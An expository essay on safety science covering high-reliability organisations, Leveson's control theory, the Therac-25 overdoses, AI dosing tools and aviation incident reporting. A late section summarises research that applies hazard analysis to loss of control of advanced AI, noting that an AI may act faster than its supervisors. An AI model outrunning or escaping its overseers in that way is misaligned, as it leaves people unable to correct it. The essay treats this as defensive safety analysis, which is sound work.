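In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe compared the answers of 1,033 nurses in 78 hospital units with the medication errors that each unit reported over the following six months. Units with higher scores reported fewer errors. The review *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* gives the coefficient as −0.29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.57 to −0.01. In a model of this type, where the logarithm of the expected count changes in proportion to the score,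 the usual reading is that one extra point multiplies the number of reported errors by

*e*^(−0.29) ≈ 0.75,

a cut of about 25 per cent. The interval runs from 1 per cent to 43 per cent, so the true association could be substantial or next to nothing.

The harder problem is that Vogus and Sutcliffe counted reports, and reporting depends on more than the number of errors. In their results, among units with low safety scores, those whose nurses trusted the manager reported more. Vogus also says in the interview that more reports of errors and near misses are a sign of a safer culture.

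This bias may strengthen the main finding. If the five habits make nurses readier to report, high-scoring units should have reported a larger share of their errors, yet they reported fewer in total. The real difference in errors would then be larger than 25 per cent. It could also be smaller, if complacent units rate themselves highly and report little. Even if the real difference is larger, the study doesn't show whether high-scoring units made fewer errors or caught more mistakes before they counted as errors.

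Other researchers have used outcomes that depend less on nurses' willingness to report, though they measured something broader than the five habits. The review *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* includes a 2006 study led by Hofmann, in which coordinators in 42 hospitals collected the outcome figures from 81 units over three months. Units where nurses described a better safety climate had fewer medication errors and urinary tract infections. The review also includes a 2010 study led by Huang of 30 intensive care units and 65,978 patients. Death rates were lower in units where staff had a higher opinion of management. Better safety climate scores were associated with shorter stays, but not with fewer deaths.

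All these studies compare units at roughly one point in time. A well-funded unit with enough experienced nurses may score well on the questionnaire and also harm fewer patients, without one causing the other. To rule this out, a hospital would have to introduce the habits in randomly chosen units and leave the rest unchanged.

### Hospital programmes

Hospitals have introduced these habits as formal programmes, but seldom in a way that would show whether they work. Vogus describes a cardiac catheterisation laboratory where staff sometimes started procedures without the patient's history and physical examination. They asked why this kept happening and agreed to meet immediately after every miss. They found that someone had often spoken up about the missing history and nobody had listened. The laboratory's own figures then improved, but a before-and-after result like this has no comparison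 group. Staff who know that managers are watching a number tend to improve it for a while whatever method they use, and a unit that starts a programme after an unusually bad spell will probably do better anyway.

The children's intensive care unit with the respiratory therapists is more informative, because the habits later disappeared. Peter Madsen and colleagues studied the unit over several years. A new leader who knew the high-reliability research introduced joint ward rounds and deference to expertise, and a poor unit became a very good one. When the leader left, staff went back to keeping to their own roles, and performance fell. Because performance rose and fell with the practices, the improvement is harder to dismiss as a coincidence. But the practices lasted only as long as the leader stayed, and an energetic person may have improved the unit in ways unrelated to the five habits.

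In *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) scored 25 children's hospital organisations in the United States on how far they had put high-reliability practices in place, and compared the scores with an index of serious harm. Neither the overall score (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05) nor the leadership score had a clear association with harm, but the safety culture score did (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.42 to 0.95).

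The culture result is encouraging, but it is one significant result from at least three tests. If the programmes did nothing and the three tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. The overall result does not prove that the programmes failed, because the interval includes a useful benefit. The analysis included only 25 of the 95 organisations invited, which is too few to detect a modest effect, and those 25 may not be typical of the rest.

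Chassin and Loeb of the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, found no hospital or health system that had achieved consistent excellence throughout (*High-Reliability Health Care*, 2013). Twelve years later, Vogus still called the lack of a tested method for making an unreliable organisation reliable "a fundamental failing in the literature". He says the carriers and control towers were already very good when the researchers arrived, and it was not clear what had made them so. He wants randomised trials. He also complains that some hospitals bundle familiar tools such as huddles and ward rounds and call the result high reliability. In one such programme, staff took "commitment to resilience" to mean that each of them should cope better with stress.

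### Safe by habit or safe by design

Researchers who study only successful organisations can easily mistake a common practice for the cause of success. If they visit only safe aircraft carriers and find constant cross-checking on all of them, they still don't know whether unsafe ones do it too. Roberts concedes that most of the research still relies on cases chosen this way, and regrets that "HRO" has become a marketing label.

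Roberts once suggested a loose test for high reliability, which was to ask how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and to count it as highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous plant could in principle fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant that had a disaster every day would still pass. They want to use accident rates for a given activity over a given time instead, and say that by this measure carrier landings are fairly dangerous compared with many other high-risk activities.

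Leveson and colleagues explain the good records differently. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and set aside separate airspace for different kinds of flight. Above all, controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it causes an accident. A carrier in peacetime has some of the same slack, because it can delay or divert aircraft in bad weather. If this is right, the Berkeley cases do not refute Perrow, who never said that loosely coupled systems must have accidents.

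For air traffic control, the Berkeley researchers largely agreed. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in a note that controllers deliberately stay far from their limits and use fixed rules, such as five-mile intervals, that err on the side of safety. Their case for the carriers is stronger. The deck is crowded, the crew is young and always changing, and they describe the ship as operating closer to its limits than anything else they studied. Leveson and her colleagues answer that the technology, at least, has changed slowly, but a technology can change slowly and still be tightly coupled.

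Leveson and her colleagues are more precise in their criticism of local authority. A sailor on a carrier's flight deck can only stop a landing, not order one. Stopping is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic at sea, so he does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. Abandoning a landing at a busy airport can be more dangerous. They mention recent near misses in which an aircraft that had abandoned its landing came too close to another taking off from a crossing runway. They still want pilots to be free to abandon a landing, but they would change the runways or procedures so that doing so does not create a new hazard.

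They also doubt that other organisations can copy the conditions the researchers observed. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Most high-risk industries lack that knowledge and cannot wait decades to acquire it. In air traffic control or peacetime carrier training, safety is also a large part of the job, so putting it first is comparatively easy. NASA's managers said that safety came first too, but before the Columbia accident they gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

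Organisations in the original research have also had accidents. Pacific Gas and Electric, whose grid control impressed the Berkeley group, later had the gas pipeline explosion at San Bruno, California, which Roberts lists among failures to operate reliably. The Enterprise, one of the two carriers the researchers followed most closely, ran onto a rock off San Diego. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding as a sign of what combat does to a good crew. But the Berkeley researchers attribute it partly to a training exercise that combined two normally run separately, so it is better evidence of the effects of overloading a crew than of the effects of combat.

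Roberts answers that the team studied units within larger organisations. Observing a careful control room does not show how well the same company maintains its pipelines. She accepts that this was a weakness and calls for more research on linked organisations, citing the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster as an example. Her answer leaves the original findings intact but makes them less useful to a chief executive who hopes to make a whole company safe by teaching it five habits.

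Near misses could in principle show whether Perrow or Weick is right. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many alarming ones from the handling of American nuclear weapons. Leveson and her colleagues remark that a follower of Perrow can read Sagan's cases as evidence of luck, while an admirer of high reliability can read them as evidence of strong defences. The number of near misses cannot settle the disagreement, but the details of each case might. The cases support Weick if most ended because somebody noticed a problem and stopped it, and Perrow if most ended because a switch happened to be in the right position. If it was mostly luck, the absence of a detonation is much less reassuring.

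Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld answered the argument from design by holding that attentive people understand a complex system better and can interrupt it, which makes it less tightly coupled in practice. This is partly right, since a five-mile gap protects aircraft only if a controller notices when it starts to shrink. But attention cannot create much time where the design has left none. The Zurich controller at Überlingen noticed the conflict with only 43 seconds left. Loose coupling and the five habits therefore complement each other, because the design provides time and the habits help people to use it. Even Dulac and colleagues, who are among the critics, say that aircraft carriers have a very strong safety culture and that other organisations can and should copy many aspects of it.

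### AI companies and AI colleagues

Some people who worry about advanced AI want the companies that build it to become high-reliability organisations. They reason that a company needs cautious habits before it has dangerous systems to handle, and that it should start while it is small, because a large company has more people who will resist the change. The relapse of the children's intensive care unit supports starting early and not relying on one leader. But if nobody has a tested method for hospitals, which have tried for years, an AI company can't simply adopt one.

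AI companies also lack most of the conditions that Leveson and her colleagues thought made the original cases special. AI engineers cannot fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers. The companies replace their models within months, learn much by trial and error, and compete to release products first. The carrier crews, by contrast, used familiar technology and had no rivals competing to land aircraft faster.

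The authority to stop may transfer better than the rest, within the limits that Leveson and her colleagues describe. Halting a model's training or delaying its release usually leaves everyone as safe as before, much as when the sailor waves off a landing. Switching off a model that hospitals already use to check prescriptions is more like abandoning a landing at a busy airport, because it removes one hazard but may create another. Somebody therefore has to plan a safe way to stop in advance.

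When a team starts using an AI tool, people may become less watchful, as Gleason's colleagues may have done at Cerro Grande. Deference to expertise also becomes harder to apply. The tool may draw on far more pharmacology than anyone on the ward knows, while the nurse knows that this patient has just vomited up the last dose. Unless somebody enters this into the tool, the nurse has the decisive knowledge, and she has to realise it when the tool's answer looks perfectly reasonable.

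## Leveson's view of safety as control

If that nurse follows the tool's recommendation, her patient may get the wrong dose even though the software calculated correctly from the record it had and the nurse did what her hospital expects. Leveson built her theory around accidents like this, in which every part works as intended but the combination is dangerous.

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor signalled that a gearbox was low on oil when the computer had just added catalyst and had only started to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the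 alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the air.

The sensor, the software and the valves all did what their specifications required. A backup computer with the same instructions would also have kept the water flow low. The plant lacked a rule connecting the flows of water and catalyst. In Leveson's version of the rule, water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must open the water valve first. The rule should also specify how much water, because some was already flowing in the accident.

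### The parts of a control loop

Leveson calls her model Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the poisoning of neighbours, and then name the hazards that could lead to them, such as a reaction without enough cooling. A safety constraint is a rule that keeps the system out of a hazardous state, like the rule about the cooling water.

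A controller is a person, machine or organisation that enforces constraints. It does so through control actions, such as opening a valve, and gets feedback on their effects, such as a temperature reading. It also needs a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how the process will respond. A thermostat's model may have only one or two variables, while an air traffic controller's mental model is very complicated. A controller without a goal, a way to act, a process model or a way to observe the process cannot do its job.

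Accidents often begin when the process model stops matching the process. The Mars Polar Lander's software treated sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had already landed. At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed operators the command sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position.

People who supervise automation also need a model of the automation. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled R. In the flight computer, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations, including a rushed captain, poor training, the chart company's failure to mention the mismatch and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains what happened, so she thinks an investigator's choice of one as the cause may reveal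 more about the investigator than about the crash.

The same loop repeats at higher levels. Managers control a hospital's wards through staffing and procedures, and regulators control equipment makers through approvals and rules. Commands go down and information comes back up, sometimes too slowly to help. A new standard can take years to write, and the technology may have changed by then.

In STAMP, an accident means that this structure did not enforce a constraint, and investigators ask why at every level. An analyst can name an unenforced constraint after any accident, just as one can find holes in Reason's slices, so a fairer test of the model is whether engineers who use it beforehand find hazards that other methods miss.

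### Four kinds of unsafe action

Leveson's method for using the model beforehand is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) sets out the steps for machine-learning software. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, and ask how each control action could cause a hazard. They then work out why a controller might act that way and write constraints to prevent it.

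Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four kinds of unsafe control action. The English reactor can illustrate them all:

- The controller does not take an action that safety requires. The computer never opens the water valve.
- It takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances. The computer adds catalyst while the condenser is out of service.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. The computer opens the catalyst valve before the water valve.
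- It stops too soon or continues too long. The computer stops increasing the water before there is enough, as it did in the real accident.

The resulting constraints can be quite ordinary. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), for example, mentions clearer interfaces, time limits and confirmation steps. The method produces a list but doesn't estimate how likely each item is, and Leveson distrusts such estimates for complex systems. But a hospital that can make only three of thirty changes will need a rough idea of likelihood to choose among them.

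### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold to cancer clinics in the 1980s. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died from their injuries. Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The hazard was that the strong beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate hardware interlocks prevented this, but AECL left most of the protection on the Therac-25 to software.

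The innermost control loop ran from the operator through the software to the patient. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, a fast, experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back and corrected it. If an operator finished a correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software could miss the change. The screen then showed an electron treatment although part of the machine was still set for X-rays.

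The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. According to the screen, the patient had received far too little radiation. The operator was used to frequent minor faults, so she pressed "P" for "proceed" and the machine fired again. The patient was alone in a shielded room, and that day the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not discover that her understanding of the treatment was wrong.

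After the first overdose, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its electron beam, and the company's engineers answered that this was impossible. After the second, in Ontario, they could not reproduce the fault. They blamed a turntable switch, changed the design and calculated that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient's injuries, AECL replied that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused them, and that it knew of no similar cases. The company's confidence rested partly on a 1983 safety analysis that left out software errors, on the grounds that testing had already reduced them.

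The hospitals lacked a feedback path to the regulator and to one another. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. The regulator therefore depended on reports from AECL, the company most certain that an overdose could not happen. The six overdoses occurred at four hospitals, and no hospital saw more than two. AECL could have connected them, but its engineers told staff at Tyler that they knew of no earlier overdoses. After a second overdose at Tyler, the operator and the hospital's physicist worked out for themselves how to reproduce the malfunction.

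The case is good evidence that blocked reports can kill people. It is also good evidence for Leveson's preference for design. The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses.

Unlike the English reactor, the Therac-25 did have a defective part, and more careful testing might have found the timing error. But fixing that error would not have prevented the sixth overdose, which a different software error caused in January 1987.

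### A tool that recommends doses

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that recommends infusion rates for heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Too much can cause fatal bleeding, and too little can let a dangerous clot form. The tool takes the patient's weight, blood test results and other drugs from the hospital's records and recommends a rate. A doctor accepts or changes it, a nurse sets the pump, and the drug acts on the patient. The laboratory later tests a new blood sample and adds the result to the records, completing the loop.

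Such a tool is safety-critical even though a doctor makes the decision. Leveson argued in 2004 that software that advises a controller still controls the process indirectly, and that errors in it can lead to accidents. Each recommendation therefore counts as a control action and can be unsafe in any of the four ways.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The blood is clotting far too slowly, but the tool does not recommend a lower rate because the laboratory has renamed the test. | The tool must sound an alarm if no result arrives on time. |
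| Unsafe in the circumstances | The tool recommends the full rate for a patient who has started to bleed, a fact that appears only in a nurse's handwritten note. | The doctor must confirm that the patient is not bleeding before accepting a rate. |
| Wrong time or order | The tool recommends an increase before the last one has had time to work. | The tool must wait for a sample that reflects the last change. |
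| Too long or too short | The tool keeps recommending the infusion until the hour of an operation. | Booking an operation must set a time for the infusion to stop. |

The timing error is hard to spot because each step looks reasonable. Suppose a change of rate takes six hours to show in the blood test, but the laboratory tests a sample every two hours. The first result calls for more heparin, so the tool recommends a 20 per cent increase, and it does the same after two hours and after four. By the time the first increase shows in a result, the rate is

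1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73

times what it was, even if one increase would have been enough. The laboratory's results are accurate and the tool has followed its rule, but its model of the patient leaves out the delay.

The prescriber needs to see which weight and test result the tool used, how old they are and what was missing, while there is still time to change the dose. A recommended dose alone gives the doctor nothing to check. The hospital needs to know what happened to patients afterwards, both when doctors accepted the recommendation and when they overrode it. Acceptance rates are a poor substitute because, like the indicator at Three Mile Island, they show only that a command was given, not whether it had the right effect.

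The vendor needs details of the cases in which the tool was wrong, including the inputs and the software version, and needs to know when a hospital changes its tests or records. The regulator needs reports of serious harm directly from hospitals and a count of how often they use the tool, since five bleeds in 500 infusions are far more worrying than five in 500,000. Information also has to get back to hospitals. If one hospital discovers that renaming a test disables a warning, the others need to hear about it within days. Therac-25 users had no channel for sharing such problems when the overdoses began.

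### Prevention before correction

Leveson illustrates her ranking of remedies with hospital tubing, which staff sometimes connect to the wrong line. Giving the tubes different connectors eliminates the hazard, because a tube no longer fits the wrong line. Rules and training only reduce the number of wrong connections, and detecting and reversing a wrong connection in time only mitigates the harm.

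For the heparin tool, a pump that cannot run above a fixed rate would eliminate the largest overdoses, whatever the software recommended. Waiting for a valid blood sample would make smaller overdoses rarer. Keeping a drug that reverses heparin within reach would limit the harm from any that still occurred.

Leveson differs from Kasneci and Kasneci in this ranking because she puts prevention first and treats their pathways as parts of the design. A report is feedback, and it does little good unless it reaches someone who can change a constraint. Recovery also depends on design, because people need information, time and a means to intervene. She also would not accept a tool's reliability as proof that it is safe.

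Leveson describes a real case in which speaking up could hardly have helped. A nurse did not give a patient a drug needed before surgery. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and no harm had followed, but this procedure was new and nobody had told the nurse about the change. The handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, the electronic record did not show whose job it was, and everyone thought someone else was giving it. Nobody investigated the case with Leveson's methods until there had been three such omissions.

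Leveson's main evidence for putting design first is the record of industries such as aviation. But aviation also has well-developed reporting and crew training, so its record cannot show how much design, reporting and training each contributed. She calls the first uses of her approach in healthcare "very promising", though many of the works she cites are theses and workshop talks. A comparison of patient harm in hospitals that do and do not use the approach would be much more persuasive.

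### The dispute with Safety-II

Leveson wrote *Safety-III* largely as an attack on Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher. Hollnagel contrasts Safety-I, in which as few things as possible go wrong, with his own Safety-II, in which as many things as possible go right. He thinks investigators should study how everyday work succeeds, because people constantly adjust to conditions that no procedure covers.

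Leveson replies that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more poison. Past success can also mislead. Clinics used the Therac-25 hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient. She sees little point in investigating why things usually go right, because "We trained people or designed devices to do those things."

A defender of Hollnagel could answer that last point from Leveson's own work. In 2004 she wrote that workers almost never follow written procedures exactly, and that when they follow them to the letter as a protest, production can break down. If so, managers who know what they trained people to do still don't know how the work gets done. Someone watching preparations for the new operation on an ordinary day might have noticed that nobody had the job of giving the drug.

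The defender could add that the quota example does not apply to Hollnagel's definition, because he means people's successful adjustments, not every welcome result. But an observer still needs to know which adjustments are dangerous, and the definition does not specify them. Leveson's list of hazards would help the observer recognize them, and watching ordinary work would help correct her model of the process.

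Weick's defenders could say that designers never foresee every hazard, so somebody has to notice the ones they missed. An operator and a physicist reproduced the fault at Tyler after AECL's engineers had insisted that an overdose was impossible. Leveson answers that organisations which followed high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years, and she cites the Texas City refinery explosion and Deepwater Horizon. Weick's defenders would probably reply that those companies professed the principles without practising them, but they would need evidence from before the accidents to make that convincing.

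### Applying the theory to AI

Dobbe draws seven lessons for AI from *Engineering a Safer World*:

1. Reliable components do not make a safe system, so developers should look for hazards in the whole system.
2. A chain of events cannot explain a complex accident, so developers should set constraints on people and institutions as well as on software.
3. A low probability of error is no guarantee, so there must be safeguards for when the model is wrong.
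4. Operators' errors are a product of their surroundings, so designers should change the surroundings.
5. Software can meet its specification and still be dangerous, so hazard analysis must include the software and the organisations that supply it.
6. Systems drift towards higher risk, so organisations need audits, investigations and reporting systems.
7. Blame discourages people from sharing what they know, so organisations need a just culture.

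One of Dobbe's cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials, relying partly on a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the system's process model left out what a false accusation does to a family. If its designers had counted debt and lost homes among the losses, they would have needed a constraint against penalising a family that had no proper way to appeal. The diagnosis is convincing, but it comes after the event. Dobbe also concedes that the flexibility of AI systems makes good process models and control structures hard to build.

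In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) set out six lessons they think the AI industry has not learned from earlier disasters. They say that organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy. They argue that a good score, like a good result on a test of bias or alignment, describes a component and cannot establish that a hospital or bank is using it safely.

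One of their examples is a model that American health organisations used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers were worried about bias, but they used past spending as a measure of illness. Black patients had spent less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. In Leveson's terms, the process model tracked cost instead of health.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient must not have. The hospital blames the nurse for missing the error, because checking the chatbot has become her job. They call her a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. Their remedies draw on Weick and Sutcliffe as readily as on Leveson, which suggests that the two schools are easier to combine in practice than their arguments imply.

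They are less persuasive when they reject questions about risk "from AI". Leveson's theory gives no reason to reject them, since an AI system that acts on its own is a controller, and analysts have to examine its goals and process model like any other controller's. Researchers have begun to use STPA this way to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies errors of timing and duration as especially difficult, because an AI may act much faster than the people supervising it.

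*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that safeguards must always match or exceed what a deployed model can do. If the model's abilities exceed the safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This constraint is hard to enforce because it depends on measuring the model's abilities accurately and in time.

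### How aviation limits machine learning

Aviation regulators have so far mostly kept machine learning away from functions where an error could cause a crash. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) reports that Europe and the United States allowed AI only in systems that were not safety-critical and did not allow it to learn in flight. Developers may use flight data to improve the software, but regulators must then certify the new version.

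Freezing a model in this way prevents changes in its behaviour that nobody has checked, but it does not help when the aircraft meets conditions that were missing from the training data. Some of the ten experts Hayes and Skogstad interviewed worried about this because flight data contain few emergencies.

Regulators are now working on rules for wider use of AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that acts under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong. It published its first proposed rules in November 2025. By 10 September 2026 it had not responded to the public comments, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and had not published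 a second proposal applying the rules to particular areas of aviation.

SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) are also preparing an industry standard for certifying machine learning, which in August 2025 they aimed to publish in June 2026. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples. The FAA says on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that traditional design assurance cannot be relied on for such systems. Research continues even on the most critical functions, which need the most demanding level of assurance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) examines one, though the paper is not FAA policy.

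EASA also suggests that some AI tools used by aviation organisations may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. An engineer who checks a tool's answer against the maintenance record the tool used has not verified it independently.

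## How error reporting works and where it fails

Testing and certification happen before a system faces its worst conditions, so an industry also needs reports from people who have just come close to disaster. American aviation learned this from two flights in the autumn of 1974. In October a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots about the incident. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. Airlines had no system for passing detailed warnings to one another, as NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) recounts.

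The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted such a system but recognised that it should not run one itself. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that pilots were unlikely to trust an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore funded the system and asked the space agency NASA to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

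### One report, step by step

Suppose a first officer misreads a chart and takes her airliner 400 feet below its assigned altitude before the captain notices. No other aircraft is nearby. That evening she reports the mistake on NASA's online form. Reporting is voluntary, and controllers, mechanics, dispatchers, flight attendants and drone operators can also file reports.

In return, she gets some protection if the FAA learns of the error in another way. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets all four conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she is not competent to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. And she must prove that she sent the report within ten days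 of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Two analysts read the report within five working days. If the captain or the controller has also reported the descent, the staff combine the reports into one record. An analyst may phone the first officer to ask what on the chart misled her. The staff then return the strip of the form with her name, address and the date, which she can keep as proof of filing. They remove anything else that might identify her and destroy the original. After that, nobody can trace the report to her, so the analysts cannot ask her any more questions.

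The staff sort every report into a broad category and select some for detailed analysis and a public database. If a report describes a hazard that can be removed, they also alert the organisation responsible. NASA cannot order a change, so any fix depends on that organisation.

The replies vary a lot, as three from 2023 show. The FAA found that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, and arranged a correction. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that crews might misread in bad weather. At Charlotte, the airport concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions, and said it was working with its controllers to ensure they gave the right ones. The first two replies describe changes that every later crew will see. The third, at least as NASA summarises it, does not explain why the controller got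 the instructions wrong, so another controller may make the same mistake.

NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 per cent of those, and controllers and mechanics sent about 3 per cent each, so the database mostly records what pilots see. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 246 reports.

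The system's successes are harder to count. In a newsletter celebrating the system's fiftieth anniversary, NASA credits it with considerably influencing the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight, and with helping to give rise to the collision-avoidance devices that both aircraft carried at Überlingen. NASA also concedes there that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

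### Where to draw the line

Reason thought that people would report their errors only if they trusted their employer. The informed culture he wanted has four supporting parts. Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide to which he wrote the foreword, defines them:

- In a reporting culture, people are prepared to report their errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, they trust that reporting is safe and know which acts managers will and will not punish.
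- In a flexible culture, the organisation can relax its usual hierarchy under pressure, as the aircraft carrier crews did.
- In a learning culture, managers can draw the right conclusions from the reports and are willing to make major reforms.

Reason placed justice early in this sequence because people would file few reports without it. But he rejected the "no-blame" culture popular in the 1990s. He wrote that it failed to confront people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things, and that it offered no way to separate blameworthy acts from honest errors. A mechanic who sees a drunk colleague go unpunished will not think the system is fair.

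Reason proposed a series of questions for deciding whether a person should be blamed for an unsafe act. Investigators first ask whether the person intended both the act and the harm, which would be sabotage. They then ask about drink or drugs. Next, they ask whether the person knowingly broke a safe procedure and, if so, whether that procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. The nurse who signed alone for a high-risk drug broke a rule that the night's staffing had made unworkable. Reason would have called this a "system-induced violation", which is mainly a problem for the managers.

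He suggested a substitution test for unintended errors. Investigators imagine someone equally motivated, competent and qualified in the same position. If that person might well have made the same error, whoever made it is probably blameless. If not, investigators check for poor training or inexperience before considering negligence.

Reason's last question is whether the person has a history of unsafe acts. He suggested extra training or counselling for people who do, and did not treat the history as proof of guilt. Even so, a nurse who reports every slip will have a longer record than a colleague who hides theirs, so managers who ask this question can easily penalise honest reporting.

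The substitution test also depends on people judging a decision as it looked at the time, which is hard once they know that somebody died. The guide describes "yellow light" rules, which managers expect staff to break but enforce after an accident. The nurse might sign alone for 200 nights with everyone's tacit approval and lose her job on the night the drug is wrong. Her conduct is the same every night, so punishing her only after an error teaches other nurses to fear bad luck and say less about their own shortcuts.

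The most disputed question is whether to punish negligence. David Marx, whose work the guide draws on, would discipline people who consciously take an unjustified risk, but not people who fail to see a risk they should have seen. The guide quotes the American Law Institute's argument that punishing negligence gives people another motive to take care. It also cites the reply by the legal scholars Robinson and Grall that someone unaware of a risk arguably neither deserves blame nor can be deterred.

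The reply is slightly overstated, since fear of punishment might make a person check more often and so discover the risk. But the same fear gives people a reason to hide what they find. Which effect is larger is partly a question of fact, and Denmark has some of the best evidence on it.

### Protection and punishment

In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to disclose the contents of its incident reports under the country's freedom of information act. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level by 1998. Two years later the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members did not report, and Parliament took up the matter.

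The resulting law came into force in August 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes its three main provisions. The law made it illegal to fail to report, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports, and barred them from using a report to prosecute the person who filed it. The protection applies only to reports filed within 72 hours and excludes accidents, deliberate sabotage and negligence due to drink or drugs.

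In the first year, Danish controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. This famous comparison overstates how much more willing controllers became to report, because the later total covers a wider range of events. The earlier 15 were all losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of these roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50. The other 930 or so concerned events that controllers had hardly reported before. Pilots already had a reporting scheme, and their reports rose by more than 75 per cent.

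A threefold increase is still large, and it lasted. Christensen puts the average for all Danish aviation at about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, slightly above the total for 2002. But Denmark introduced mandatory reporting, confidentiality and immunity together, and the air traffic service added a briefing campaign and electronic forms, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from immunity alone.

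After analysts noticed many reports of aircraft or vehicles nearly straying onto a runway in use, the authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. The authority traced the problem mainly to leisure flyers at one airport with a complicated layout. Recorded runway incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The campaign may have caused part of the early rise by making people more alert. The later fall is better evidence of a real improvement than most such falls, because the total number of reports remained high.

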